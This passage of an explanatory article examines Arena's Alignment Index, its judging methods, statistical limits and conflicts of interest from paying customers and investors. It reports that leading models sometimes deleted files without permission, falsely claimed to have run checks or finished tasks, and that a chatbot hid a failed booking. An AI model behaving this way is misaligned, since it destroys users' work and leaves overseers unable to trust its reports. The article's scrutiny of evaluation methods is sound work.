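On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its new funding, Arena published the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 of these sessions. The index covers three kinds of misbehaviour, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("AI model evaluation platform Arena's valuation nearly doubles in ten months to $3.1 billion"). These are taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

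Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Arena reported that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

Votes would be a poor way to find such failures because users may reward a false report of success, as simulated users did when a chatbot hid a failed booking. Arena says the index compares what models did in sessions rather than counting which answers users preferred, so the index appears to depend on votes much less than the main ranking does.

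The index still depends on people in other ways. Arena's users choose the tasks, and whether deleting a file counts as misbehaviour depends on what the user asked for. A person or a language model also has to read each session and decide whether misbehaviour occurred. Few companies would pay people to read 90,000 sessions, and a language model would have its own biases. A week before the index came out, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If one company's model did the labelling, related models might rank too high.

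A model's rank also depends on which sessions it gets. If users bring it harder or riskier work than they bring to other models, it has more chances to fail. If 90,000 sessions were divided equally among the models, each would get about 3,300. That is enough to measure common failures, but not to rank models by a failure that happens once in several thousand sessions.

### A neutral judge with paying customers

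Arena's money comes largely from the industry it ranks. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, infers from how fast Arena grew that its early revenue came from a small number of leading AI developers and large enterprises. Yet in its October announcement, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was taking on this role. Angelopoulos had earlier thanked voters for sustaining a "free and independent" platform.

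Arena's customers pay by use, not by subscription. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes charges based on how many comparisons, votes and prompts a customer's evaluations use, while the voters are unpaid. A developer unhappy with its rank could quickly reduce Arena's income by buying fewer evaluations. If developers pay for private tests this way, the limit on variants that Singh and colleagues proposed before the paid service existed would now reduce that income too.

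One of Arena's investors also has an interest in its ratings. Khosla Ventures, which co-led the October round, was an early backer of OpenAI, whose models did well in the Alignment Index that day. Labour vendors such as Scale AI have faced similar questions about their owners' interests. There is no evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer or an investor, and doing so would risk the reputation that makes its results worth buying.

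Arena has published its ranking code, some of its votes and the full history of its leaderboards. Outsiders can rerun the code on the public votes to find errors in the calculation. Voters don't know which models they are judging, so brand loyalty can't help a customer's model.

That person can't see the private tests, however, so they can't tell whether a new model's score is the only one its developer received or the best of 27. Arena knows how many variants each developer tested and could publish that number beside each score, so that readers could allow for the selection.
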